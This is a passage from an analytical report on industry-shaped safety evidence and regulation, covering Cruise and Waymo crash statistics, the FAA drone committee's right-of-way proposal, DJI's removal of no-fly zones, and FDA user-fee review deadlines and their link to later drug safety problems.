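| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Cruise's two services together had about 60.5 crashes per million miles, 7% below Cruise's own benchmark and almost four times the rate for Uber's drivers.

The Uber figure is probably too low, because robotaxi companies had to report every contact, however slight, while Uber drivers may not have told the company about every bump. But Waymo reported under the same rule as Cruise, in the same city, and crashed about a quarter as often. Only 2 of Cruise's 44 crashes caused injuries, a rate of 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.7 for Uber. Two crashes are too few to support a conclusion, and Chen and Shladover concluded that the data could not yet show whether automated cars were safer than human drivers.

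On 2 October 2023, five days after Cruise's September announcement, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise vehicle did not detect that she was underneath it, and it then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes how Cruise's statements to NHTSA about a crash led to a criminal charge. On a video call with NHTSA the morning after the crash, Cruise employees did not mention the dragging, and a technical fault stopped that part of the video from playing. They sent NHTSA the full video that day, but the written report they filed that afternoon left out the dragging, and they did not correct it in a follow-up report ten days after the crash.

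California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November 2024 Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and send prosecutors annual reports. In return, they deferred the prosecution for three years.

One crash reveals little about a crash rate. But Cruise's method might well have counted this one as someone else's fault because another driver caused the first impact, even though the Cruise car presumably made the injuries worse by moving again. The false report is more troubling for the statistics, because researchers rely on crash reports that the companies write themselves.

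Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, illustrates the problem using reports from all the companies that operate automated cars. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that read only the companies' descriptions recognised this in 7 of the 26. In at least 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment, the description did not mention the airbag.

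### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes much more than Tesla or Cruise. Its safety page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and anyone can download its mileage, crash lists and benchmarks. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure compares about 3 crashes with the 58 expected from the human benchmark.

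Waymo counts the crashes it reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police reports and traffic estimates for the counties where its cars drive. In that rate, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. It also raises the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

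Both adjustments are reasonable. Without the second, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%. Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

A less obvious problem is that robotaxis often drive empty, so their crashes have fewer people to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes had nobody inside. In a sample of crashes from all operators, 28% of those with a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Leaving out empty robotaxis raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the original difference. Waymo has a good reply: its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and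 airbag crashes have fallen just as much as injury crashes.

Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful one.

### The insurers' study

The most useful outside check is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes.

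Most of the work went into making the crash reports comparable. Robotaxi companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, which few human drivers would report to the police. The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records. They then removed incidents in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had happened, which made up about a quarter of the total. This left 736 crashes from all companies.

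Then they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but not those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. Of all the crashes, 22% met this standard, including 89 of Waymo's, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports a resulting rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

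Judgements like these could easily be wrong, but only very large errors would reverse the result. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes, more than three times as many as it had, to match the human rate. Jang applied a similar test, using written criteria and a language model, and classed 26.8% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its advantage would still be about 61%. The human figures include only reported crashes, and around half of all crashes go unreported, so the comparison may somewhat understate Waymo's advantage.

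The study still depended on Waymo for its mileage. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had 10, but crash rates can't be calculated from these counts without mileage. A company with a good record has more reason to publish its mileage than one with a bad record, so Waymo's results should not be treated as representative of the industry.

The overall results from IIHS and Waymo agree fairly well, but the results by city do not:

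| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | Change according to Waymo (injury crashes) | Change according to IIHS (police-reportable crashes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |

The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, and IIHS had little data for Austin. But Waymo's injury rate is similar in every city, while the human benchmark is more than three times higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, so most of the variation in Waymo's percentages comes from the estimates of human driving. A figure such as "90% fewer" for one city is therefore less reliable than the finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes in every city.

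Car insurers fund IIHS, which makes it an interested party. Insurers want accurate information about risk and save money when there are fewer claims, but they could also lose customers if people gave up their own cars for robotaxis. It is hard to say which way these interests would push the study. Waymo's safety page also quotes IIHS's chief research officer praising the company's transparency, under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". But IIHS published the unflattering result for Austin, and it criticised the federal reporting system as inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of robotaxis.

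Rear-end crashes can be compared without mileage data. Among the more serious ones, Jang found that driverless cars struck another car only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The insurers' researchers found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones, which counts against the explanation that driverless cars have a low ratio because they brake abruptly and get hit more often.

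### The dispute in New York

Waymo's critics have made statistical errors too. In July 2026 Open Plans, a group that campaigns to reduce driving in New York, and a research programme at Hunter College compared Waymo with the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile but 50% more crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

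The second figure was based on 3 Waymo crashes in about 220 million miles nationwide, compared with 16 crashes in 1.75 billion miles by New York's for-hire fleet. In one of the three, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit the stopped traffic (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). The report's uncertainty ranges overlapped, at 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire fleet.

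The definitions were a worse problem. The magazine City Journal, which favours letting robotaxis into New York, pointed out that the city counts a for-hire crash as serious only if an injury threatens life or is likely to cause long-term disability. By that definition, the for-hire fleet had 16 crashes with a death or serious injury, 15 of them fatal. For all New York vehicles, under a broader definition, there were about 13 such crashes for every fatal one. City Journal applied the citywide ratio to for-hire cars and estimated that Waymo was about eight times safer. That estimate is a guess, but it shows how much the definition matters.

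By 7 August the researchers had retracted their safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). The web page for Open Plans' report, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, now calls Waymo's preliminary safety record "encouraging" but still argues that regulators should compare robotaxis with professional drivers. That request is fair because robotaxis would mostly replace those drivers, but Waymo says that no public data allow the comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

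### Freeways, school buses and extra trips

Neither Waymo's figures nor the insurers' study covers freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo's researchers, gives human crash rates for freeways as well as city streets, to be used for comparison. But Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles so far to make that comparison.

Crash rates also miss some dangerous driving on city streets. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall to stop its cars from driving past school buses picking up or dropping off children in Austin, but more incidents followed.

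A car can pass a stopped school bus many times before it hits a child, so a low crash rate doesn't rule out this danger. It also doesn't rule out robotaxis blocking ambulances, which may cause deaths without any collision. The senators who wrote about Tesla also want NHTSA to collect reports of such incidents.

A low crash rate per mile also does not guarantee fewer crashes in a city. Streetsblog (2026) objects that Waymo's cars have not replaced dangerous car trips. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but this is wrong. If every Waymo mile replaced a human-driven one, total mileage could rise more than fivefold before injury crashes reached their old level, but every Waymo mile adds some risk if passengers would otherwise have taken the train. The effect on a city depends on which trips people give up, which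 crash rates do not measure.

### Permits and looser rules

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, approved permits for Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides on 10 August 2023. Cruise had already published its claim of 54% fewer collisions, which may have helped. The company-funded benchmark came out seven weeks after the decision, so it could not have influenced it. Crash reports up to that month put Cruise's crash rate at about four times Waymo's, but the commission approved both companies, which suggests that it did not base its decision on a comparison of crash rates. Waymo has since cited its safety figures in a filing to the commission, so the company evidently thinks that they help.

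In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the Standing General Order by raising the amount of damage that makes a minor crash reportable. It is unclear whether the companies' statistics influenced this decision. The change reduced the companies' paperwork and brought the rule closer to the one for human drivers. Companies must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment, so the change should have little effect on Waymo's main results. But counts of all reported crashes across 2025 will show an apparent improvement that is partly due to the new threshold.

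The amended order still did not require companies to disclose their mileage. IIHS and the two senators want NHTSA to require it, and Waymo supports fuller reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. Waymo already publishes its mileage, so the requirement would add almost no burden for it, while a competitor with a worse record would have to reveal that record. This gives Waymo a commercial reason to support a rule that would also help the public.

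Favorable crash statistics have not been enough to change the law. The robotaxi industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository as part of a wider federal framework, but Axios reported in July 2026 that legislation in Congress remained stalled. In New York, Waymo's permit to test with a safety driver expired in March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul also withdrew her support for a bill that would have let the company operate in the state outside New York City.

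## Rules and safeguards proposed by drone companies

Drone companies have tried to shape safety through both regulation and product design. Amazon, Wing (the delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) and dozens of other organisations helped the US government plan a new regulation. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, programmed its aircraft not to fly near airports, but removed those blocks in the United States more than a decade later.

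The regulation concerns flight beyond visual line of sight, in which the operator cannot see the aircraft. Pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window, a duty called "see and avoid". A drone has nobody on board to do this, so since 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has generally required operators of small drones to keep them in sight and give way to all other aircraft. A company that wants to fly further must apply for a waiver or exemption and explain how its drone will avoid other aircraft. This process is tolerable for a trial but would be a slow way to build a national delivery service.

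### A committee led by the industry

In June 2021 the FAA convened a committee to recommend rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. Its final report, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2022), contains 70 recommendations on subjects ranging from pilots' exams to noise tests.

An executive from Amazon and one from Air Methods, an air ambulance company, co-chaired the committee. Zipline, UPS, Skydio and Wing each led one of its eight working groups. A drone trade group, a drone communications company, a drone test site and a railway led the other four. Pilots' associations and privacy campaigners were members but led no working groups.

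Of the 86 voting members, 64 approved the report (20 of them with comments), 10 rejected it, and 12 abstained or didn't vote. The supporters included the air traffic controllers' union and the Flight Safety Foundation, neither of which sells drones. The opponents included Airbus, the airline pilots' union, associations of private pilots and helicopter operators, and three civil liberties groups.

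### How much risk is acceptable

The committee wanted the FAA to set an "acceptable level of risk" for all of these flights, with one figure for people in other aircraft and another for people on the ground. Both would match the fatality rates of general aviation, which covers private flying and most other civil flying outside the airlines. The committee reasoned that the public should accept drones that are no more dangerous, because it already accepts those rates.

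One weakness of this approach, as with robotaxis, is that a low accident rate doesn't guarantee few accidents. By the committee's figures, aircraft that rely on pilots' eyesight have a mid-air collision about once every 1.08 million flight hours, or roughly 12 a year. If drones flew 100 million hours a year and collided at the same rate, there would be about 93 collisions. Fewer of them would be fatal, because nobody is inside a drone.

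The proposal also allowed drones with up to 800,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, the same as a 1,320-pound light aircraft flying at about 117 knots. An 80-pound delivery drone flying at 60 miles an hour has about 9,600 foot-pounds. Several dissenting members complained that the committee had not justified the 800,000 foot-pound limit.

### Who gives way

The most disputed recommendation was to give drones the right of way over some crewed aircraft. Below 400 feet and away from airports, drones would have priority over any aircraft that was not broadcasting its position, but would give way to those that were. Aircraft broadcast their position with ADS-B, which finds it by satellite and transmits it about once a second, or with a simpler beacon. Within 100 feet of a structure, such as a power line, drones would have priority over all crewed aircraft.

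This would save drone companies money. A receiver for broadcasts is small and cheap, whereas detecting an aircraft that isn't broadcasting takes radar, cameras or microphones. The committee said openly that drones would be approved faster if they didn't need these sensors.

It also argued that drones could improve safety by taking over some dangerous jobs, such as inspecting power lines by helicopter, which had caused 25 accidents and 43 deaths over four decades. That is a real benefit, though it comes to about one death a year. Drones would still save those lives under a rule requiring them to detect every aircraft, unless the extra cost kept them from being used.

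The committee's other main argument was that few aircraft fly so low. A study of recorded flights near one stretch of power line estimated 2.2 collisions per 100 million hours of drone flight close to the line, even if nobody took evasive action. That is about a fortieth of the rate for visual flying. The study was not otherwise public, and it is weak evidence about open farmland, where pilots have no power line to avoid.

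Finally, the committee argued that see and avoid doesn't work very well anyway. It cited research suggesting that pilots spot about 70% of the aircraft in their field of view, assumed that they can see only a quarter of the sky, and concluded that they detect and avoid 17.5% of the aircraft around them. Reducing the figure this way is doubtful, because a slow drone can't catch a faster plane from behind, so most of the danger lies ahead, where the pilot is looking. Elsewhere in the report, the committee used the 70% figure without reducing it. Giving up the lookout would more than triple collisions if it prevents 70% of them, but would increase them by only about a fifth if it prevents 17.5%.

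Drones are harder to see than planes. The committee cited *Cleared to Land* (2019), an experiment by Ryan Wallace and colleagues that the FAA reproduced in its *Statement of Concurrence / Non-Concurrence* (2022). Ten pilots flew a small Cessna towards a runway in Oklahoma, knowing a drone might be nearby. They saw the drone on 12 of 40 passes. They saw it on half of the passes when it was moving from side to side, but on only 3 of 22 when it hovered.

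### The dissenters

Iris Automation, which makes collision-avoidance systems for drones, drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. It argued that because pilots can't give way to a drone they can't see, every drone should have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Iris would presumably sell more equipment under that rule, but its argument is hard to fault.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents more than 300,000 people, objected that many balloons, ultralights and other light aircraft can't easily carry the broadcasting equipment, that the units can fail, and that some flights have permission to switch them off. AOPA also denied that low-altitude airspace is nearly empty, quoting a notice the FAA had sent to drone pilots two days earlier, which warned that helicopters often fly below 400 feet. AOPA argued that the proposal "merely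 shifts risk to an unwilling/unknowing party".

AOPA has its own financial interest in the rules. It opposes any unfunded requirement for its members to buy equipment, and it prefers a rule requiring drones to detect all other aircraft, which would put the cost on drone companies.

The committee replied that it was not forcing anyone to buy anything. It noted that nearly half of the general aviation fleet, 107,000 of 220,000 aircraft, already had ADS-B, and suggested that the government restart a subsidy for the rest. It also said that a drone would still have to avoid any aircraft it had detected, whoever had the right of way. That would do little to protect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position if the drone carries nothing that can detect it.

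The process also drew complaints. AOPA said that a subgroup with members from several working groups had agreed on a right-of-way compromise, but the committee's leaders dismissed it and substituted their own version. Six aviation organisations, including AOPA and the airline pilots' union, signed a joint letter accusing the leaders of ignoring dissent. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wanted compulsory privacy rules, wrote that industry representatives "led the [committee], set its agenda, and dominated in numbers". The drone industry's trade association, AUVSI (2022), praised the process as "transparent and deliberative".

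If AOPA's account is right, the committee discarded its best evidence. A compromise between pilots and drone makers would have given the FAA more information about safety than a majority vote in a committee with so many drone companies.

### One encounter

Suppose a vintage plane with no electrical system is flying at 100 knots, 300 feet above farmland and far from any airport. A delivery drone is flying straight towards it at 50 knots. They are closing at 150 knots, or about 253 feet per second.

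Under the existing rules, drones must give way to other aircraft. To get a waiver, a company must show how its drones will avoid them, for instance with ground observers, radar or cameras. Zipline's drones detect other aircraft with microphones, so even a small drone can carry a detection system. If the system misses an aircraft, the company is responsible for the failure.

Under the committee's proposal, the drone needs only a receiver for broadcasts. The plane isn't broadcasting, so the drone carries on, and the pilot has the duty to get out of its way. How long the pilot has depends on when he sees it:

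| Distance at which the pilot sees the drone | Time to collision if the drone hovers | Time to collision if it approaches at 50 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 747 feet (average for hovering drones in the experiment) | 4.4 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| 1,593 feet (average for moving drones) | 9.4 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| 2,324 feet (longest in the experiment) | 13.8 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

FAA guidance to pilots allows 12.5 seconds to recognise a collision threat and manoeuvre away from it. To have that much time, a pilot would need to see an approaching drone from almost 3,200 feet away, which nobody in the experiment did. The pilot would need to see a hovering drone from 2,110 feet, which happened on 2 of 40 passes. The averages overstate how well pilots did, because they leave out all the passes on which the pilot saw nothing. An object on a collision course also seems to stay still in the windscreen,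 which makes it harder to notice.

If the plane were broadcasting and the drone picked up the signal three nautical miles away, the drone would have 72 seconds to move. The rule therefore works well for aircraft that broadcast. For other aircraft, it gives the duty to avoid a collision to the party less able to do so, and safety depends mostly on the two aircraft never meeting.

### The proposed Part 108

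In *FAA Must Adopt UAS BVLOS ARC Recommendations to Forge Regulatory Path* (2022), published a week after the report, Wing called on the FAA to adopt the recommendations. The FAA took almost three and a half years to publish a proposed rule, known as Part 108, and missed a congressional deadline.

The proposal of August 2025 kept the committee's central idea. As Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains, crewed aircraft would in some circumstances have to yield to drones unless they broadcast their position through ADS-B or another approved device. Drones would not get this priority in three situations:

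- The crewed aircraft is arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport.
- It is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports.
- It is over an area in the FAA's highest category of population density.

None of these exceptions would help the pilot over the farmland. Accepting other devices might help him if he could carry one with its own battery. The population exception suggests that the FAA did not simply copy the committee. The committee had argued that population density was a poor guide to risk on the ground, partly because people spend only about 7% of the day outdoors.

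The proposal drew about 3,100 comments. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period to ask specifically about broadcasting devices and the right of way, so it evidently did not consider the pilots' objections settled. General Aviation News (2026) describes the aircraft that would lose priority as those that "choose to remain" dark (not broadcasting), but the pilot of a plane without an electrical system may not have much choice.

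A month later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the FAA's planning in *Transforming Aviation* (2026). The FAA had proposed that drones detect and avoid other aircraft, but it had not set out how to achieve two-way communication between them. GAO recommended that the FAA assign roles and set milestones for this. In the encounter above, two-way communication would let the drone warn a pilot who carried a suitable receiver.

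The final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026. The FAA is required by law to issue it by 7 December but had not done so by 3 December, when Ryan reported on the deadline.

The committee does not seem to have made approval faster. More than five years after its first meeting, companies still needed waivers or exemptions, and Congress eventually set the timetable. The committee had more influence on what the rule would require. If the right-of-way provision survives, drone companies will avoid the cost of detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position across much of the country. They may still not get everything they want, as industry officials in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the rule only a starting point for commercial scale.

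### Crashes without a flight count

The committee's chairs claimed a "stellar safety record" for drones. They reported no deaths and one serious injury in all flights under the main US rules, but they described the number of flights only as "many", so readers can't calculate a rate. The committee seems to have recognised the problem, because it recommended adding drones to the surveys the FAA uses to estimate how much aircraft fly, and encouraging operators to report safety problems voluntarily.

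A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If something has never happened in N hours of flying, one can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/N per hour. To show that drones have mid-air collisions less often than once in 1.08 million hours, the companies would need about 3.2 million hours of flying without one, or more than 19 million ten-minute deliveries.

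Zipline has published one of the few large exposure figures. In 2025 it announced that its drones had flown 100 million miles, and it says they have never seriously injured anyone. By the same rule, the true rate could be as high as 3 serious injuries per 100 million miles. American road traffic kills about 1.3 people over that distance, so Zipline's record is encouraging but can't yet show that its drones kill fewer people per mile than cars do. Much of its flying has been in Rwanda and Ghana, so the record may not predict how safe the drones would be in the suburbs of Dallas.

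Other companies have had well-publicised crashes. In 2022 a Wing drone came down on power lines in Queensland, Australia, and cut off electricity to about 2,000 customers. In December 2024 two Amazon drones fell at a test site in Oregon when their sensors misread their height in light rain and the software shut off the motors. In October 2025 two more Amazon drones hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. Nobody died in these accidents. Comparing the companies' safety would require knowing how many hours each company's drones flew.

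The missing comparison matters especially for the right-of-way dispute. Flights under waivers were subject to whatever precautions the FAA required, so even a good accident rate from those flights would not show how safely drones will operate once aircraft that don't broadcast their position have to avoid the drones.

### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI began building no-fly zones into its drones in 2013. The software compared the drone's satellite position with a stored map. The motors would not start inside a restricted zone, and a drone flying toward one would stop at its edge. After a government employee crashed a DJI drone on the White House lawn in January 2015, the company issued an update that blocked flights over central Washington. A later version let registered users unlock some zones themselves, but the most sensitive ones required DJI's approval.

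At the time, many buyers were beginners who knew nothing about airspace, and there were few rules for them to learn. DJI also had an unusually strong commercial reason to prevent accidents. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that it had about 74% of the US consumer market. With that share, it would bear most of the damage a disaster did to the industry, even if another company made the drone.

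On 13 January 2025 DJI announced that it would replace its restricted zones in the United States with warnings based on FAA maps. A pilot who enters one of these areas now sees an alert and can dismiss it, but flying there without permission is still illegal. DJI had already made a similar change in several European countries.

DJI said that regulators had caught up. The FAA now publishes its own maps and requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. DJI also argued that responsibility belongs with the operator. The blocks had obstructed people who were allowed to fly, including police and fire crews who had to ask DJI to unlock their own aircraft. A month earlier, Congress had passed a law that could keep DJI's new products off the US market, but the company denied that politics influenced the decision.

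Critics thought the change would put aircraft at risk. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that it could have an enormous effect, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. He had helped run the system, so he knew it well but also had a stake in its reputation. His point is sensible because the blocks were most useful against people who don't read warnings, even if a warning may be enough for a professional.

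Four days before the announcement, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and put it out of service. The old system was still in force that day, so the collision is evidence that the blocks had gaps, not that removing them was dangerous.

There is little good evidence on how many incursions the blocks prevented. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but these are a poor measure of incursions. Pilots in the Oklahoma experiment missed the drone on 28 of 40 passes even though they were looking for it, and two of those who saw it did not recognise it at first. The number of reports also depends on how many people own drones and how worried pilots are about them. A better test would use radio receivers near airports to count incursions by DJI drones and by other makes, before and after January 2025. If the blocks worked, DJI's share of incursions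 should have risen after DJI removed them.

No US law required DJI to have the blocks, so it could remove them without the FAA's permission, much as AI companies have revised safety policies they wrote themselves. The blocks had annoyed customers and had not led the government to treat DJI more leniently. In December 2025 the US communications regulator stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, including DJI's, over national security concerns that no-fly zones around airports did not address.

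## Drug companies' fees in exchange for review deadlines

In the 1980s, American drug companies complained that the FDA took too long to review new drugs. In 1992, they agreed to pay the agency fees in exchange for faster decisions.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA uses the fees to hire more reviewers and commits to deciding on most applications by a deadline. Patients' groups that wanted new medicines sooner also supported the arrangement. Their alliance with the drug companies resembles Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, but the patients' groups, unlike the Baptists, wanted to use the product.

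### The fees and the deadlines

In the 2025 fiscal year, a company paid $4.3 million for each application that included clinical data, plus an annual fee of just over $400,000 for each product on the market, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs professionals. The FDA's user fees, including those on generic drugs and medical devices, supply about half of its total budget and around two-thirds of its budget for human drugs. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its funding for the agency above a set baseline. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains that this condition stops the fees from replacing taxpayers' money.

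The application fee pays for a decision by a certain date, and a company owes it whether the FDA approves or refuses the drug. The FDA aims to decide within six months on a "priority" drug, one that would significantly improve on existing treatments, and within ten months on a standard one. For entirely new drugs, these periods begin after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the targets are about eight and twelve months from submission.

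The FDA promises to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications, and it usually does better. According to its *Performance Report to Congress*, the FDA met the deadline for 38 of 40 priority applications for new drugs submitted in the 2024 fiscal year, and for 27 of the 29 standard applications that had come due. A decision can be an approval or a refusal with a list of things to fix. According to preliminary figures, the FDA approved 76% of that year's priority applications and 68% of the standard ones in the first round.

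### 127 meetings with the industry

The act lasts five years at a time. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026). BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, helps negotiate the renewals.

Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry agree on a "commitment letter" that lists the deadlines and the agency's other promises, and Congress then receives the finished deal. The package for the last renewal, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2022), included the negotiated goals and proposed wording for the law. Congress can change the terms, but the FDA can no longer collect the fees if Congress misses the expiry date, so Congress has a good reason not to reopen the deal.

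The current act expires on 30 September 2027. Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026* that the FDA and industry held 127 negotiating sessions over its replacement. Consumer and patient groups had seven meetings with the FDA. The last took half an hour, and the FDA told them there that the negotiations were over (FDA, 2026). The log on the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists the topics of 57 of the industry sessions, from November 2025 to early January 2026. Fourteen were about reviewing drugs before approval, 12 about money and 6 about the safety of drugs already on sale.

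The number of meetings doesn't prove that the industry got its way, since many of the topics were technical and the industry was paying. But the outsiders' complaints at a meeting in April 2026 were substantive. According to minutes published by the FDA (2026), they worried that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety, and several objected that the deal contained no measure of whether the fees were producing faster, safer drugs for patients. They also criticised the exclusion of independent researchers from the FDA's planned technical meetings with companies on drug safety.

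Congress added most of the act's safety provisions later. At first the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing applications. The 2002 renewal let it spend some of the money on monitoring new drugs in their first few years on sale. After Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which had caused heart attacks, in 2004, the 2007 renewal allowed the FDA to order companies to run studies after approval, change their labels and set up risk programmes, which restrict how doctors and pharmacists supply a dangerous drug. It also led to Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and health records for signs of harm.

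Some of the newer safety commitments are deadlines. For example, the FDA has 90 days to respond when a company submits its plan for assessing a risk programme. This deadline may be useful, but meeting it shows that the FDA responded on time, not that the programme protects anyone.

The FDA published the proposed letter for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026. The deadlines for reviewing drugs stay the same, RAPS reports. Most of the changes described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) concern meetings, factory inspections and fees:

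- A company would pay half the application fee if its application included data from an early-stage trial begun in the United States after 1 October 2027.
- An outside assessor would examine why the FDA refuses applications or misses deadlines in the first round.
- The FDA could extend a deadline once, by three months, to let a company deal with problems found at its factory.
- The FDA would keep investing in Sentinel.

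The extension is sensible because it gives the FDA an alternative to refusing the drug or rushing the review. But it applies only to manufacturing problems, not to doubts about side effects.

The FDA must send the proposal to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* quotes an FDA official who doesn't expect the November elections to affect the renewal.

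### How much faster

The FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application in 1992, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median time to approval is now 12 months for standard drugs and 8 months for priority ones. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), but its current figures match the FDA's own. Reviews now take less than half as long as in 1992, even allowing for some exaggeration from comparing an average with a median. A few very slow reviews raise an average but hardly affect a median.

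Most of the gain in review speed came before 2016. Since then, the median review time for priority drugs has stayed between 6.9 and 8 months, so the recent renewals have preserved that speed more than they have increased it.

The best evidence that the deadlines themselves mattered comes from *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), which studied the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. It estimated that once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and that the rate dropped about twelvefold by the eighth. For standard drugs, the deadline was 12 months at first, and approvals bunched in the twelfth month. After 1997 the deadline was 10 months, and the bunching moved to the tenth. Reviews might have sped up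 anyway as the FDA gained staff and computers, but a general improvement in efficiency wouldn't make approvals bunch at the deadlines.

The bunching seems to have continued. Median approval times in 2025 were 8.0 and 12.0 months, almost exactly when the deadlines fall.

### Approvals at the last minute

Reviewers who hurry to meet a deadline may miss something. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) tested this by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. In the figures first published, the odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times higher for drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label, were 4.4 times higher.

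FDA staff wrote to the journal to dispute the data. The researchers made corrections, which the journal published in July 2008, so the original odds ratios are not the final result. Whether a drug counts as a last-minute approval depends on its exact dates and on which deadline applied, so an error in either can put it in the wrong group. So few drugs are ever withdrawn that moving two or three from one group to the other can change the result. Even before the correction, the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8.

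The 2012 paper re-examined the question over a longer period, with different co-authors. It followed 337 new drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006 and adjusted for disease, year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience with the FDA. The ranges below are based on the paper's standard errors.

| Problem after approval | Odds ratio for last-minute approvals | Approximate 95% range |
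|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stops selling one form of the drug | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Last-minute approvals also led to about 70% more safety alerts per drug. The direction of these results is fairly convincing, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. If companies eventually withdrew 2% of the drugs approved at other times, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean they withdrew about 12% of the last-minute approvals, while the bottom of the range would mean only 3%.

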